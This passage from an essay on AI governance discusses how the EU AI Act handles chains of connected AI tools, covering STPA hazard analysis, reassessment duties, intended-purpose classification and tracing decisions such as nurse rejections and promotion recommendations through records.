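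The work STPA requires also grows more slowly than the number of combinations. A chain with 30 instructions in its control structure gives analysts 120 questions in the third step. Adding a connection that carries a single instruction adds four questions, and analysts must recheck the scenarios it affects. They therefore don't have to start again after every change, as long as someone tells them about it. Mylius suggests that language models could take over more of the analysis because the method is so systematic. That would reduce the analysts' work further, though someone would have to review the models' analysis.

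European law will require some reassessment. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that from December 2, 2027, certain organizations must assess how a high-risk system affects people's fundamental rights before they start using it, and must update the assessment if relevant elements change during use. The Commission is collecting comments on a template until January 15, 2027. It would help if the final version made clear that relevant changes include a new connection, a retrained model, a different threshold and a cut in the number of reviewers. Cutting reviewers can change the outcome as much as a new model does.

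Assemblies of older tools may stay outside the rules for longer. Under Article 111, the rules apply to most high-risk systems that were on the market before a cutoff date only once their design changes significantly. An employer could argue that connecting two old tools doesn't change the design of either one.

### Combinations nobody intended

The Act classifies a system by its *intended purpose*, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider must classify the system before putting it on the market, which is usually before any customer has connected it to anything.

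According to the Commission, if a company presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. This matters because many narrow roles now go to general-purpose models, but the rule still concerns only what a provider said about one product.

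A combination of tools can acquire a purpose that nobody chose. Suppose a company uses one tool to summarize meetings and another to search its internal documents. The summaries tend to credit whoever spoke most. Managers making promotion recommendations start asking the search tool who led which project, and it answers from the summaries. Quiet employees gradually stop appearing in the answers. Managing workers is one of the Act's high-risk areas, but neither supplier intended this use and the company never decided on it. If someone noticed, a lawyer could argue that the company has changed the search tool's purpose under Article 25(1).

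Other combinations fall outside the Act however well people understand them. The Act covers only AI systems, and the two booksellers' pricing rules probably don't qualify, since each just multiplied a number. Standalone systems also count as high-risk only if their use is on the Act's list. That list includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but probably not the insurer's automatic settlement of claims for damaged roofs.

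An investigator can use records to find what a statement of purpose leaves out by starting from an outcome and working backward. This requires every tool to record its version and attach the same case number to its input and output, and the organization to log which files a person opened. The employer could then pick 50 rejected nurses at random and trace each rejection through the folder and the "license" field to the original CV. To confirm that the CV reader determined the outcome, the employer could correct the field and rerun the rest of the chain.

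In this example, the records would reveal the fault even if nobody had drawn the connection on a diagram. They would be less useful for the promotions, because a manager who reads an answer and forms an impression leaves nothing that links the search to her recommendation. A company could log every search and ask managers what they relied on, but this would require monitoring its staff quite closely, and people don't always know what influenced them.

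Records are also hard to combine when different organizations hold them. A hospital can trace a rejection to the CV reader, but only the supplier knows what changed in the version released that week, and privacy law may limit how long either of them can keep the file. The EU's database of exempt systems doesn't currently solve this problem, because the required documentation covers a tool's intended purpose and the reasons for its exemption, but not which other tools its customers have connected it to.
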